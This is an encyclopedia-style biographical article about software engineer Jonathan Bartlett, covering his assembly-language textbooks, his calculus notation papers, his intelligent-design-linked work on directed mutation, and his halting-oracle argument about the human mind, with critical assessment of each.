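# Jonathan Bartlett: software engineer, textbook author and critic of the computational view of mind

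## Software engineer and textbook author, from 2004

Jonathan Bartlett is an American software engineer and author. His first book, *Programming from the Ground Up* (2004), is a free textbook that teaches beginners to program in assembly language, a readable form of the instructions that a processor executes directly. He has since written textbooks on electronics, calculus and cloud computing, and he publishes research on mathematics, biology and the theory of mind. Readers interested in AI tend to come to him for his argument that human minds can do things no computer program can.

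Bartlett does his academic work through the Blyth Institute, a small research and publishing organisation. He is also a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence (the Bradley Center), which holds that people are not machines, and he writes for its news and commentary site, Mind Matters. The Bradley Center belongs to the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Mainstream biology rejects this view. Some of Bartlett's research concerns intelligent design.

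### Engineering career

The published biographies are short and undated. AbeBooks' author note for the first book lists Bartlett as "Chief Nerd in Charge" at New Medio, designing custom software for other companies. According to the note, Bartlett had earlier worked at EDS, an IT services company, in the department for midrange computers, business machines that fall between PCs and mainframes. Bartlett had also been Manager of Internet Systems Development at Wolfram Research, which makes the mathematical software Mathematica.

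Another version of the note, on the FreeComputerBooks page for *Programming from the Ground Up*, lists him as Director of Technology at New Media Worx and mentions that he spent some time as a webmaster for several companies. This version is probably older, since the blurb beside it describes Princeton's use of the book in the present tense, while the AbeBooks blurb uses the past tense. The show notes to ID the Future's *Jonathan Bartlett on the Growing Evidence of Designed Mutations* (2026), a re-released podcast interview, describe him as a "software R&D engineer" without naming an employer.

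### *Programming from the Ground Up*

The book's copyright notice is dated 2003. On 23 December of that year, Bartlett (2003) told followers of the project in *Book to be released soon* that he and his editor, Dominick Bruno, hoped to finish by mid-January. The paperback came out in July 2004.

Anyone may copy, distribute or change the text under the GNU Free Documentation License, which requires altered versions to stay under the same licence. Bartlett lets readers use the code examples even without crediting him. Chris Eagle adapted the book for a different assembler (the program that turns assembly language into the numeric instructions a processor runs). The US Naval Academy's website hosts a copy of the adaptation, *X86 Assembly From the Ground Up using NASM* (Eagle and Bartlett, 2010).

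Most introductions to programming start with a high-level language such as Python or C, in which a single command can stand for several processor instructions. In *Programming from the Ground Up*, Bartlett (2003) complains that readers finish such books still asking "how does the computer really work?" He starts instead with assembly language. Every high-level language is built on machine language, in which each command is a number or a sequence of numbers. Assembly language replaces those command numbers with short letter codes that people can remember, but otherwise stays very close to what the processor executes.

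Before any programming, the reader gets a chapter on the machine itself. Bartlett compares memory to a wall of post office boxes, each with its own number (its address) and each holding one number from 0 to 255. Everything else is interpretation. The word HELLO sits in memory as 72, 69, 76, 76, 79. The same stored number could be a letter, a price, the address of another box or part of an instruction, and nothing in the box shows which. The processor treats a number as an instruction only when a special register, the instruction pointer, points to it. Bartlett asks readers to stop and think about this, because programs make little sense without it. (The chapter has its slips. It gives the largest number that two boxes can hold together as 65536, which is one too many.)

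### A program, line by line

The book's first program only stops. Without comments and set-up lines, it has three instructions:

```
movl $1, %eax
movl $0, %ebx
int $0x80
```

The chapter *Your First Program* explains them one at a time. The instruction `movl` copies a value from a source to a destination, so the first line puts the number 1 into `%eax`, a register, which is one of a handful of very fast storage slots inside the processor. The dollar sign marks the 1 as a plain number. Without it, the processor would fetch whatever was stored at address 1.

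An ordinary program cannot open a file or even end by itself. It has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each kind of system call has a number, and on the 32-bit Linux used in the book, 1 is the number for exit. The second line puts 0, which means success, into `%ebx`, where Linux reads the exit status, the number a program leaves behind to report success or failure.

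So far the program has only filled two registers. The third line is an interrupt, which suspends the program and hands control to Linux. Because `%eax` contains 1, Linux ends the program.

To try this out, the reader runs an assembler to turn the text into numbers, then a linker to add the information Linux needs to load the file. The program produces no visible output, but typing `echo $?` after running it prints its exit status, 0. Bartlett tells readers to change that 0 in the code, rebuild the program and see the new number. This small experiment already introduces the reader to registers, system calls and the border between a program and its operating system, all of which a first lesson in Python would hide.

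The second program finds the largest number in a list. Bartlett notes that a person scanning a list keeps track of the place reached and the highest number so far without noticing, whereas a programmer has to assign storage to each. The program uses `%edi` for the position, `%eax` for the current number and `%ebx` for the largest so far. The list has thirteen numbers followed by a zero, which marks the end because the program has no other way to detect it.

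The program loads the first number and stores it as the largest so far. It then enters a loop, where it compares the current number with zero and jumps to the exit if they match. Otherwise it adds one to the position and loads the next number, whose address is the start of the list plus four times the position, since each number takes up four bytes. If the new number is bigger than the largest so far, the program copies it into `%ebx`. Either way, it then jumps back to the top of the loop.

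| Position (`%edi`) | Current number (`%eax`) | Largest so far (`%ebx`) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 34 | 67 |
| 3 | 222 | 222 |
| 13 | 0 | 222 |

To exit, the program only has to put 1 into `%eax` and trigger the interrupt, because Linux reads the exit status from `%ebx`, which already holds the answer. `echo $?` then prints 222. This works only for answers up to 255, because Linux keeps just the lowest eight bits of the status.

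### Readers and critics

Bartlett's publishers have long advertised the book's use at Princeton and DeVry. The Princeton claim is true. The 2004 schedule for Princeton University's *Introduction to Programming Systems* lists six of the book's chapters and three of its appendices as required reading, spread over three weeks, and most of the rest as recommended. The 2005 schedule also required parts of it. By 2007 the course offered it as the alternative to a newer textbook, *Computer Systems* by Randal Bryant and David O'Hallaron, and in 2008 the course still accepted either book but preferred Bryant and O'Hallaron's. The evidence for the DeVry claim is much weaker. The claim appears in the AbeBooks blurb and in the introduction to Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett*, an interview about his later assembly book, but neither names a course or a year.

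In that interview Bartlett recalls that the technology site Slashdot "picked up the story" and that the article drew over a thousand comments. The page for *Learning Computer Science via Assembly Language* (johnnyb, 2004) confirms the count, showing 1,328. But "johnnyb" is also Bartlett's username on the book's project site, so he very likely submitted the story himself.

The submission claimed that the key difference between mediocre and excellent programmers is whether they know assembly language, but offered only the writer's own experience as evidence. Even if excellent programmers are more likely to know assembly, that would not show that learning it makes anyone better, because keen programmers are the most likely to learn it for its own sake.

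Some commenters agreed with the general idea. One, gweihir, said it is very hard to explain a pointer (a stored address) or a buffer overflow (a common security hole) to someone who knows no assembly. Others thought attention to the processor distracts programmers from bigger gains. DonGar described a firewall whose developers worried about tiny inefficiencies in their code while the program searched through lists of several hundred items for every packet of data. Replacing the lists with a better data structure tripled the firewall's speed. This is a good argument against fussing over the processor, but it does not address gweihir's point about understanding programs.

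Bartlett's later case for assembly is closer to gweihir's. He told Mind Matters that most programmers will never need to write it, and compared those who know it to racing drivers, who may not service their own cars but drive better for knowing what is under the bonnet. He says programmers without that knowledge cannot see why some features are slow and are baffled when an error comes from a lower level. This claim is more plausible than the one on Slashdot, although it too rests on his experience. FreeTechBooks' *Programming from the Ground Up* (2005) quotes a similar recommendation from the software writer Joel Spolsky, who advises working through the book even if you will never use assembly again.

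Bartlett wrote the book to teach assembly to complete beginners. On a mailing list about Linux in schools, Bartlett (2004), in *ISO*, mentioned someone who was using it to teach a 13-year-old, but he now says that very few people used it as their first programming book. Princeton's students in 2004 had studied C for five weeks before they opened it, and by 2008 the course required substantial programming experience on entry. Most of the book's readers seem to have been people who could already program and wanted to know what their programs were doing.

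### The 2021 rewrite and the other textbooks

*Learn to Program with Assembly*, which Apress published in November 2021, is essentially a new version of the first book for 64-bit processors. The original covered processors with four-byte registers, which could address about four billion bytes of memory. Registers on 64-bit machines are twice as wide, and Linux changed its conventions for them. A 64-bit version of the exit program puts 60 instead of 1 into the register `%rax`, puts the status into `%rdi`, and calls the kernel with the `syscall` instruction. The book still uses Linux, but it comes with a ready-made software environment (a Docker image) for readers with Windows or a Mac.

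Bartlett also added subjects that the first book left out:

- Floating point, the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts.
- Object-oriented programming, which bundles data together with the functions that work on it.
- Exception handling, which sends a program to separate recovery code when something goes wrong.
- Garbage collection, which finds memory that a program can no longer reach and frees it for reuse.

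The last three are features of high-level languages that most programmers use without seeing how they work, and the book gives a short implementation of each in assembly. The garbage collector builds on the first book, which had readers write a simple memory manager to hand out memory on request.

Bartlett acknowledges that few jobs require assembly language. The uses he lists are writing compilers and operating systems, speeding up graphics and mathematics libraries, and programming very small devices. One of his examples, the PIC10F220 chip, has too little writable memory to hold the words "small microprocessor".

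He describes his textbooks as "books that people don't know they need to read", and says he plans each one from the viewpoints of both a complete beginner and a professional. He says the electronics books he found were either collections of projects, which never taught how the parts fit together, or close to graduate physics, and even the advanced ones had little on the practical art of designing circuits. In *Electronics for Beginners*, he aims to make a newcomer a "beginning artful practitioner" who can read engineers' circuit diagrams and talk to them in their own terms.

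The cloud computing book is for people who already write software. In an article listed on his Mind Matters author page, *Jonathan Bartlett*, Bartlett refers readers to the book for an explanation of microservices, a way of building a large application from many small programs that communicate over a network.

*Calculus from the Ground Up* grew out of the calculus class Bartlett teaches at a homeschool co-operative. He told ID the Future that he hated the available textbooks and was "pretty sure" most of them had been written to make children hate calculus. While working on a replacement, he found what he calls a couple of new things in calculus, which became research papers.

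## The Blyth Institute and its research, from 2012

Bartlett directs the Blyth Institute in Broken Arrow, a suburb of Tulsa, Oklahoma, and his research papers list it as his affiliation. Mind Matters' *The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective* describes it as a think tank that explores the relationships between biology, cognitive science and engineering. Neither that article nor the announcement of the institute's 2012 conference names a founder or a founding date, but the institute was running by mid-January 2012, when registration for the conference was open. Bartlett has written or edited much of what it has produced since.

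### The conference, the books and the journal

The institute and Oral Roberts University, a Christian university in Tulsa, jointly hosted the Engineering and Metaphysics conference at the university on 15 and 16 June 2012. According to Mitchell (2012), in *ORU Engineering Department hosts Engineering and Metaphysics 2012 Conference in June*, the organisers wanted to explore how "non-reductionistic" views of humanity, which treat people as more than their physical parts, affect engineering and design. They also asked whether engineering could help with metaphysics, the study of what reality is ultimately like. The plenary speaker was Walter Bradley, a professor of mechanical engineering at Baylor University. The Discovery Institute later named the Bradley Center after him.

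Dominic Halsmer, then dean of science and engineering at Oral Roberts, summarized for Mitchell the case for mixing the two subjects. He said natural systems show engineering far beyond anything people can produce, yet people can reverse engineer them, which "strongly suggests that such systems were engineered in the first place." The last step is weak because reverse engineering works on anything whose parts help keep the whole going. Natural selection preserves whatever helps an organism survive and reproduce, so it would also be expected to result in such parts.

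The conference papers became *Engineering and the Ultimate* (2014), which Bartlett edited with Halsmer and Mark Hall and contributed chapters to. *New Book Ties Engineering to Philosophy* (2014), a notice on a blog about faith and science, describes the book as definitely Christian, with both Catholic and Protestant authors, and as friendly to intelligent design overall, with one contributor, Alexander Sich, as an exception. The notice presents the book as an attempt to free engineering from pragmatism and recover the older idea that engineers' designs reflect a beauty already present in nature.

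Bartlett and Eric Holloway edited the institute's next collection, *Naturalism and Its Alternatives in Scientific Methodologies* (2017). It is about methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists should look only for natural causes, and what research might look like without it. In 2018 the two launched a journal, *Communications of the Blyth Institute*, with Holloway as managing editor and Bartlett as associate editor. Mind Matters lists four papers from the first issue, including one by Holloway on creativity and machines and one by Bartlett on teaching calculus. The other two are about the classification of the human senses and the abuse of scientific authority.

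Bartlett told ID the Future that the journal is peer reviewed and that papers in *Science Robotics*, *BMC Biology* and elsewhere have cited it. He thinks it has had an "outsized impact" for the hours spent on it. That may be true for such a small journal, although a citation can be critical or made in passing.

### Making second derivatives behave like fractions

The calculus research began with a complaint about notation. A derivative measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes. It is usually written dy/dx, which looks like a tiny change in y divided by a tiny change in x. Mathematicians call these tiny changes differentials. Since the nineteenth century, most mathematicians have treated dy/dx as a single symbol rather than a fraction, but students and engineers often treat it as a fraction, and this generally works for first derivatives. For example, inverting dy/dx gives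 dx/dy, which is the correct derivative of x with respect to y.

It stops working with the second derivative, usually written d²y/dx², which measures how fast the rate of change is changing, as acceleration does for speed. Bartlett and Asatur Khurshudyan, who worked at the Institute of Mechanics of Armenia's National Academy of Sciences, show the problem with a simple case in *Extending the Algebraic Manipulability of Differentials* (2018). Let y = x³, so the first derivative is 3x² and the second is 6x. Now suppose x depends on time, with x = t², so dx/dt = 2t.

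If d²y/dx² were a real fraction, multiplying it by (dx/dt)² would cancel the dx² and leave the second derivative of y with respect to t. This gives 6x × (2t)², which is 24t⁴ because x is t². But substituting t² for x in y = x³ at the outset gives y = t⁶, which has a first derivative of 6t⁵ and a second derivative of 30t⁴, so the fraction method's answer is too small by 6t⁴. The standard remedy is a chain rule for second derivatives with an extra term that supplies the missing 6t⁴.

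Bartlett and Khurshudyan argue that the notation is at fault. The letter d is an instruction to take a differential, so d²y means d(d(y)), and d²y/dx² describes taking the differential of y twice and then dividing by dx twice. That is the wrong order. Bartlett (2018) explains in *Simplifying and Refactoring Introductory Calculus* that finding a second derivative means taking a differential, dividing by dx, taking another differential and dividing by dx again. The second differential is therefore taken of a fraction, dy/dx, whose denominator may itself be changing.

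Calculus has a rule for the differential of a fraction, the quotient rule: d(u/v) = (v du − u dv)/v². With dy as u and dx as v, it gives

```
d(dy/dx) = (dx · d²y − dy · d²x) / dx²
```

Dividing by dx once more completes the second derivative:

```
d²y/dx² − (dy/dx)(d²x/dx²)
```

The first term is the usual notation and the second is what it leaves out. To test the new version, take the same example. The whole expression now equals 6x. Multiplying both sides by (dx/dt)², which is 4t², cancels each dx² as it would in ordinary algebra:

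```
d²y/dt² − (dy/dx)(d²x/dt²) = 24t⁴
```

dy/dx is 3x², or 3t⁴, and d²x/dt² is 2, because x = t² and t is now the independent variable. The subtracted term is 6t⁴. Moving it to the other side gives the right answer, d²y/dt² = 30t⁴, without a special chain rule.

Some early reviewers objected that d²x/dx² must be zero, since dx/dx is always 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. Bartlett and Khurshudyan correctly reply that in their notation d²x/dx² is no longer the derivative of dx/dx. Putting x in place of y in the new formula gives d²x/dx² − (dx/dx)(d²x/dx²), which is zero whatever value d²x/dx² has.

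Bartlett and Khurshudyan acknowledge that the idea has precedents. Gottfried Leibniz, who invented the dy/dx notation, treated what is now called the independent variable as one whose differential stays constant. If dx is constant, d²x is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the usual notation is right. The usual notation fails in the example because x depends on t. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler gave a method for converting an equation with a chosen independent variable into one without, and his substitution is practically identical to the corrected formula. Bartlett and Khurshudyan add an argument for bringing the full form back into use.

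They also derived a formula for swapping the two variables: the second derivative of x with respect to y is minus the second derivative of y with respect to x, divided by the cube of dy/dx. For y = x³ this gives −6x/(3x²)³, or −2/(9x⁵), which matches the result of inverting the function first. The swap can make a hard equation easy to solve. For example, if the second derivative of y equals y times the cube of dy/dx, then the second derivative of x with respect to y is −y, and integrating twice gives the solution. The formula was already known, though the authors and several early reviewers at first thought it was new. The authors now present it as an example of what good notation lets people work out without memorising.

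Public reactions from mathematicians are hard to find. Bartlett told ID the Future that *Mathematics Magazine* had reviewed his calculus work after publication, but he did not say what the reviewer thought of it. The algebra is sound, so other mathematicians are left to judge whether the longer notation is worth the trouble. The corrected third derivative has four terms, and Bartlett and Khurshudyan themselves switch to a compact, non-fractional notation when the expressions become unwieldy.

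Fite and Bartlett (2022), in *Total and Partial Differentials as Algebraically Manipulable Entities*, put the scheme on firmer ground. Maria Isabelle Fite and Bartlett imagine a hidden variable q on which every other variable depends, and define dy as the difference in y when q grows by an infinitely small amount. This gives dy a meaning of its own, without a dx beneath it. They also take on partial derivatives, which measure the effect of changing one variable while holding the others still. These cause trouble even at the first derivative. Suppose f depends on x and y, which both depend on t. The standard rule is

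```
df/dt = (∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dt)
```

Treating the derivatives as fractions and cancelling turns the right-hand side into df/dt + df/dt, which implies that 1 = 2. This happens because ∂f stands for two different things, the change in f when only x changes and the change when only y changes. In a 2018 footnote, Bartlett had suggested labelling each partial differential with the variables that are allowed to change, so that the two can't be confused.

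In the 2018 teaching paper, Bartlett applies an idea from software to calculus courses. Programmers use "code debt" for the mess that builds up when they keep adding to a program without reorganising the rest, and "refactoring" for tidying it. Bartlett thinks calculus courses have a similar debt. He proposes that students take differentials first and then solve for whichever derivative they want. From xy = 5 they get x dy + y dx = 0, and can then use ordinary algebra to find either dy/dx or dx/dy. In his own classes he has moved limits, the usual starting point, to the end of the course. He reports that students find this easier, but the paper doesn't compare his classes with one taught in the usual way.

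### Adding up infinite series

Bartlett, Gaastra and Nemati (2018), in *Hyperreal Numbers for Infinite Divergent Series*, apply the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary number line to include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers, to sums that grow without limit. Logan Gaastra, then at the University of Michigan, had proposed the basic idea in a student seminar; David Nemati was at the Blyth Institute. The three write ω for the number of positive integers. Since the first n whole numbers add up to n²/2 + n/2, they give 1 + 2 + 3 + … the value ω²/2 + ω/2. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) reaches the same value in *Evaluating the Infinite*, which does not cite their paper. The two methods give different results for sums that swing back and forth. Bartlett and his co-authors conjecture that (−1)^ω = 0, reasoning that 1 and −1 are equally likely and average to zero. But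 they also rely on the transfer principle, which carries basic truths about the real numbers over to the hyperreals. For every whole number n, (−1)ⁿ is either 1 or −1, so by transfer (−1)^ω must also be 1 or −1, and the conjecture is false for the hyperreals. Ord accepts that the answer depends on whether ω is even or odd, which in turn depends on a choice made in constructing the hyperreals. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … his method gives −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, where Bartlett and his co-authors get 1/4. Ord notes that averaging over the possible choices might also give 1/4, but says such an average is difficult to define.

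### Measuring whether mutations are directed

Bartlett's work in biology questions the textbook claim that mutations are random. He told ID the Future that biologists never established this for mutations in general, and that cells have known mechanisms for producing mutations likely to help them. To measure how much these mechanisms help, he uses active information. Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, and William Dembski, a mathematician and leading advocate of intelligent design, developed this measure to estimate how much help programmers give to computer simulations of evolution. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, the active information is log₂(q/p) bits, so each bit represents a doubling of the chance of success.

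Bartlett gives the example of a building with 1,000 floors and 1,000 rooms on each. Ten of the million rooms contain a million dollars, and a visitor may open one door. A visitor who knows nothing else has a 10 in 1,000,000 chance of finding money, or 1 in 100,000. Then someone who watched the money go in tells the visitor that all ten rooms are on the fifth floor. The chance rises to 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100. This is a thousandfold improvement, equivalent to about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The visitor will still open the wrong door 99 times out of 100, which Bartlett uses to show that a search can have a great deal of direction and still fail nearly every time.

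His clearest biological example is the immune system. When the body meets an unfamiliar infection, certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes, which can produce antibodies that fit the invader better. An antibody has one part that sticks to the invader and another that alerts the rest of the immune system. Nearly all the mutations fall in the genes for the sticking part, where a change might help. Bartlett puts this target at about 500 letters of DNA out of billions. Narrowing three billion letters to 500 would by itself provide about 22 bits of information. He accepts that the mutations within the target seem to be largely random. He also points out that children do not inherit these altered genes, so the example shows that cells can direct mutations, but not that evolution works this way.

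An obvious objection is that most mutations with any effect are harmful. Besides his point about wrong doors, Bartlett offers a thought experiment in which an organism has a single gene that can take ten forms, all designed in advance and each best in some environment. If the environment stays the same for long, organisms with the best form for it will outbreed the rest. Nearly every new mutation will then be harmful, even though every possible form was designed. The argument works, but it means that a high proportion of harmful mutations is not evidence for or against design, so the case has to rest on the measurement.

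A commenter in *Bartlett: Measuring Active Information in Biological Systems*, a thread on the science-and-religion forum Peaceful Science, noted that Bartlett's equation is almost the same as the likelihood ratio, a standard test statistic, and accused him of reading too much into the size of the result. In a small sample, chance alone can produce a large value. Suppose one mutation in a hundred would be useful by chance, and a biologist finds one useful mutation among ten. The measure comes to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits of apparent direction, yet nearly 10% of such samples would contain at least one useful mutation by chance.

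The other problem is the baseline. A commenter in another Peaceful Science thread worried that Bartlett was confusing "random" with "uniform". When biologists call mutations random, they mean that mutations do not arise because they would be useful, not that all mutations are equally likely. Chemistry makes some far more common than others. Bartlett agrees that nobody expects uniform mutation, but replies that chemistry alone gives no reason for the bias to favour useful changes, so a bias that does favour them needs explaining. His argument is reasonable if the pattern holds across many genes, but in a single gene it could be luck. The commenter suggested using mutations in DNA with no function as the baseline, which would be a better test because it would allow for some of the ordinary chemical bias.

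### Where the direction comes from

The standard reply is that natural selection can produce the bias, so even if some mutations are directed, they do not require a designer. An animal whose immune cells concentrate their mutations in the part of the antibody that binds to its target will survive more infections than one whose cells mutate at random. Its offspring inherit the machinery that makes the new antibodies, though not the antibodies themselves. Over many generations, selection can refine that machinery as it refines an eye or a wing.

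Bartlett answers that this moves the problem back in time and makes it harder. He relies on Dembski's work on the "search for a search", which treats finding a good search method as a search in its own right. In the building example, suppose the visitor has no informant and picks a floor at random. The chance of picking the fifth floor is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of then opening a winning door is 1 in 100. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000, exactly the same as in a blind search. The tip provided 10 bits of information, which equals the improbability, in bits, of finding the right floor by luck. Mind Matters summarises an article in which Bartlett concludes more generally that directed evolution is unlikely to be a by-product of undirected evolution.

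The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the visitor picks the floor blindly, and mutation mechanisms do not evolve that way. Small variations arise in mechanisms that already work, and natural selection keeps the ones that leave more descendants, so a slight bias in a useful direction can spread and then improve. Defenders of Dembski's argument can answer that this succeeds only in a world where small improvements lead to larger ones, and that such a world already contains the information. But that answer shifts the argument from mutations to why nature is orderly enough for selection to work, which measuring mutations in a cell cannot settle.

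Bartlett does not reject every kind of evolution. He told ID the Future that directed mutation makes some forms of it more likely. He suggested that an early organism might have carried information that guided its descendants, much as an installation CD uses a single program to fill an empty hard drive with thousands of others. He sees many problems with this idea too, but finds it more plausible than the Darwinian account. He also accepts that someone could study directed mutation without believing in intelligent design.

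His two main papers on the subject appeared in *BIO-Complexity*, a journal founded to test the claims of intelligent design. The Discovery Institute funded its publisher, the Biologic Institute, and both Marks and Dembski have served on the journal's editorial board. One paper sets out the measure, and the other argues for "evolutionary teleonomy", the idea that evolution moves towards a purpose because of a code within the organism. Because the journal has close ties to the movement, acceptance by its reviewers is weaker evidence for the work than acceptance by a mainstream biology journal. Bartlett (2023) makes a related argument in *Organon F*, a philosophy journal outside the movement, claiming that information theory and the theory of computation can show what teleonomy can and cannot do in evolution.

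The project may be most useful as a guide for experiments. Proving that a mutation is directed usually takes a series of experiments to find the mechanism and show how it works. Bartlett proposes calculating active information first, so that biologists know which mutations are worth testing. He says he has found one mutation that nobody had known to be directed, though no experiment has yet identified a mechanism. At the time of the interview, he was looking for biologists to run new tests.

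## The 2014 argument that human problem-solving exceeds computation

In "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving", one of his two chapters on computation for *Engineering and the Ultimate*, Bartlett suggests that people may solve problems using something no computer program has. His argument starts from a limit on computers that Alan Turing discovered in 1936.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

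Turing wanted to know what a step-by-step procedure can and cannot do, so he imagined a simple machine that could follow one. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a fixed number of states, one of which it is in at each step. A finite table of rules determines, for each state and each symbol under the head, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With enough time, such a machine can run any algorithm. A modern computer is far faster, but it cannot solve any problem that a Turing machine cannot.

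The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

It follows from Turing's work that no program can give the right answer in every case. Lecture notes from the University of Washington prove this in a few lines. Suppose someone has written a program, Halt(P, y), that returns true if program P stops on input y and false if P runs forever. A program is only text, so it can take its own text as input. Now use Halt to build another program, Q:

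```
Q(P):
    if Halt(P, P) is true, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If Q stops when run on its own text, Halt returns true, which makes Q loop forever. If Q runs forever, Halt returns false, which makes Q stop. Both cases are contradictory, so Halt cannot exist.

Turing soon added the idea of an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer in general. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other. Wolfram Science's *Oracles [for universal systems]* explains that an oracle that could determine whether one universal machine would halt on any given input could therefore answer the halting question for every machine. But a Turing machine equipped with this oracle would have its own halting problem, which the oracle could not solve, because the proof above also applies to machines with oracles.

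### Fermat's Last Theorem as a halting question

Many famous problems in mathematics are equivalent to asking whether some short program stops. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. This program looks for a counterexample:

```
total = 6
repeat forever:
    for all whole numbers a, b, c ≥ 1 and n ≥ 3 that add up to total:
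        if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, stop
    add 1 to total
```

The first pass tries one combination, in which a, b and c are 1 and n is 3. The second tries four. Each pass covers only finitely many combinations, so the program eventually reaches every possible counterexample. It stops when it finds one, and runs forever if Fermat was right.

Andrew Wiles completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, so the program never stops. Nobody could have learned this by watching it run.

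### From solved problems to an oracle

Eric Holloway, who edits books and a journal with Bartlett, describes the chapter briefly in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*. The outline here relies on such published accounts rather than on the chapter itself. Bartlett proposes to model the human mind as a halting oracle, and the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Open problems like Fermat's are equivalent to halting questions.
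2. No algorithm can answer every halting question.
3. People keep answering halting questions that had defeated everyone before them.
4. The mind may therefore be more than an algorithm, and an oracle is a way to model the difference.

The last step does not follow deductively from Turing's result, which rules out an algorithm that answers *every* halting question. People have answered some of these questions, but many algorithms can do that too. Bartlett needs a reason to think that no algorithm could match what people do.

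The companion chapter applies the halting problem to measuring the complexity of software. An engineer might want such a measure because the obvious alternative, counting a program's loops and function calls, can be misleading. According to the University of Washington notes, any program can be converted into one with a single loop. The Fermat program is only a few lines long, yet it took more than 350 years to show that it never stops. However, no tool could automatically calculate a measure that depends on the answer to the halting question for every program.

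Decades before Bartlett's argument, the logician Kurt Gödel ended a 1939 lecture on Turing's work by remarking that a machine would never be able to replace the human mind, according to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013). The philosopher Jack Copeland has made the more cautious point that nothing now known rules out the brain being a machine more powerful than Turing's. Bartlett goes further by treating people's success at solving problems as evidence that the mind has an oracle.

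The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that even an oracle may not capture the full power of human understanding. In the abstract of his talk *The Problem of Modelling the Mathematical Mind* (2012), listed on MERLOT, he introduces a "cautious oracle", a more human version of Turing's, and argues that it still falls short.

None of these arguments has settled the matter. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such argument is generally accepted in the way the proof of the halting problem is. Bartlett and Holloway could reply that they are offering an explanation of the evidence, not a proof, though their explanation would still have to be better than the alternatives.

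### Holloway's partial halting oracle

The most common objection is that people cannot answer every halting question, whereas a true halting oracle would answer any of them immediately. For example, if a program searches for a solution to a problem that nobody can solve, nobody can tell whether the program will stop.

Holloway accepts this and replies that the mind may be a partial halting oracle, which answers the halting question for only some programs but still exceeds any algorithm. To show that the idea makes sense, he takes the set of problems a complete oracle can solve and removes one. Infinitely many problems remain, and no algorithm can solve all of them. The same is true if he removes infinitely many problems, as long as they are the right ones.

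Holloway also suggests how we might detect an oracle. Suppose an inventor wants a computer to find the next hit app by trying every possible program until one produces the desired result. Many programs never stop, so the search could get stuck. The computer can avoid this by running many programs a little at a time, but that is very slow. An oracle, even a partial one, would speed up the search by discarding programs that run forever. Holloway concludes that we can infer that an oracle was involved when that best explains how a search performs.

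Another objection applies Turing's proof to people. A sceptic could write a program that predicts what you will say about it and then does the opposite, so that you must get it wrong. In Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer's Halting Problem* (2021), Holloway replies by imagining an algorithm with an oracle, an infinite table that lets it say correctly whether any ordinary program halts. The sceptic can still trick this algorithm with a program that contains the algorithm itself, so being tricked does not prove that people lack an oracle. This is correct, but an ordinary algorithm would be tricked too, so the exchange supports neither side.

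Holloway does not think an infinite table could exist in the physical world, so he argues that if people did outperform all algorithms, they would have to be interacting with a non-physical realm.

### Can a finite record point to an oracle?

People have answered only finitely many halting questions, and for any finite list of questions, a program can get them all right by storing the answers. Holloway could fairly ask where those answers came from, but success on a finite list of problems, however long, cannot prove that people exceed every algorithm.

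Answering infinitely many questions doesn't require a partial oracle either. As a student, Holloway thought of tracking a program's memory and, if it returned to an earlier state, concluding that the program would run forever. This method works for every program confined to a fixed amount of memory, and there are infinitely many of those. It fails in general because a program like Fermat's can keep using larger numbers without repeating a state.

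A much cruder program could also match mathematicians' achievements. It lists every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics, starting with the shortest, and stops when it finds one that settles the question. As long as Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only those axioms, as mathematicians believe, this program would eventually have proved the theorem too. People's advantage over the program is that they are vastly faster, but the halting problem is about what an algorithm can do with unlimited time.

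Holloway's example of the app search relies on speed, but better algorithms speed up searches too. His more everyday evidence is that it is very hard to prove formally that even simple programs will halt, yet programmers routinely write complex programs that need to halt. But programmers mostly choose designs that make it easy to see whether a program will halt, such as a loop that goes through a list once, and they also write programs that freeze.

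The evidence would be stronger if people could answer the halting question for every program up to a length greater than a full description of a brain and everything it had learned. An ordinary algorithm would then no longer be a good explanation, because no program can settle the question for all programs much longer than itself. Suppose a short program could do this for every program up to a million characters long. A slightly longer program could use it to discard all those that never stop, run the rest, and print the first number that none of them printed. If this new program were under a million characters, it would be on its own list, so it would have to print a number that no program on the list prints, which is impossible. However, mathematicians needed more than three centuries to answer the halting question for one program of a few lines.

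As things stand, the inference to an oracle fails. Holloway does not specify which questions the partial oracle can answer, so successes seem to support it even though any failure can be placed outside its range. The rival explanation, that people search cleverly and build on what others have learned, fits the history better. As one would expect of a difficult search, Wiles worked on Fermat's theorem for years using methods that others had developed, and the proof he announced in 1993 had a gap that took about another year to repair.

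### Ewert's algorithmic mind

Winston Ewert, a programmer and Bradley Center colleague of Bartlett's, starts from the halting problem and reaches the opposite conclusion about the mind. According to the show notes for Intelligent Design the Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026), he holds that any cognitive task can be expressed as a version of the halting problem and that a sophisticated algorithm can model human problem-solving. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* contrasts this view with Penrose's position that human cognition is not computational.

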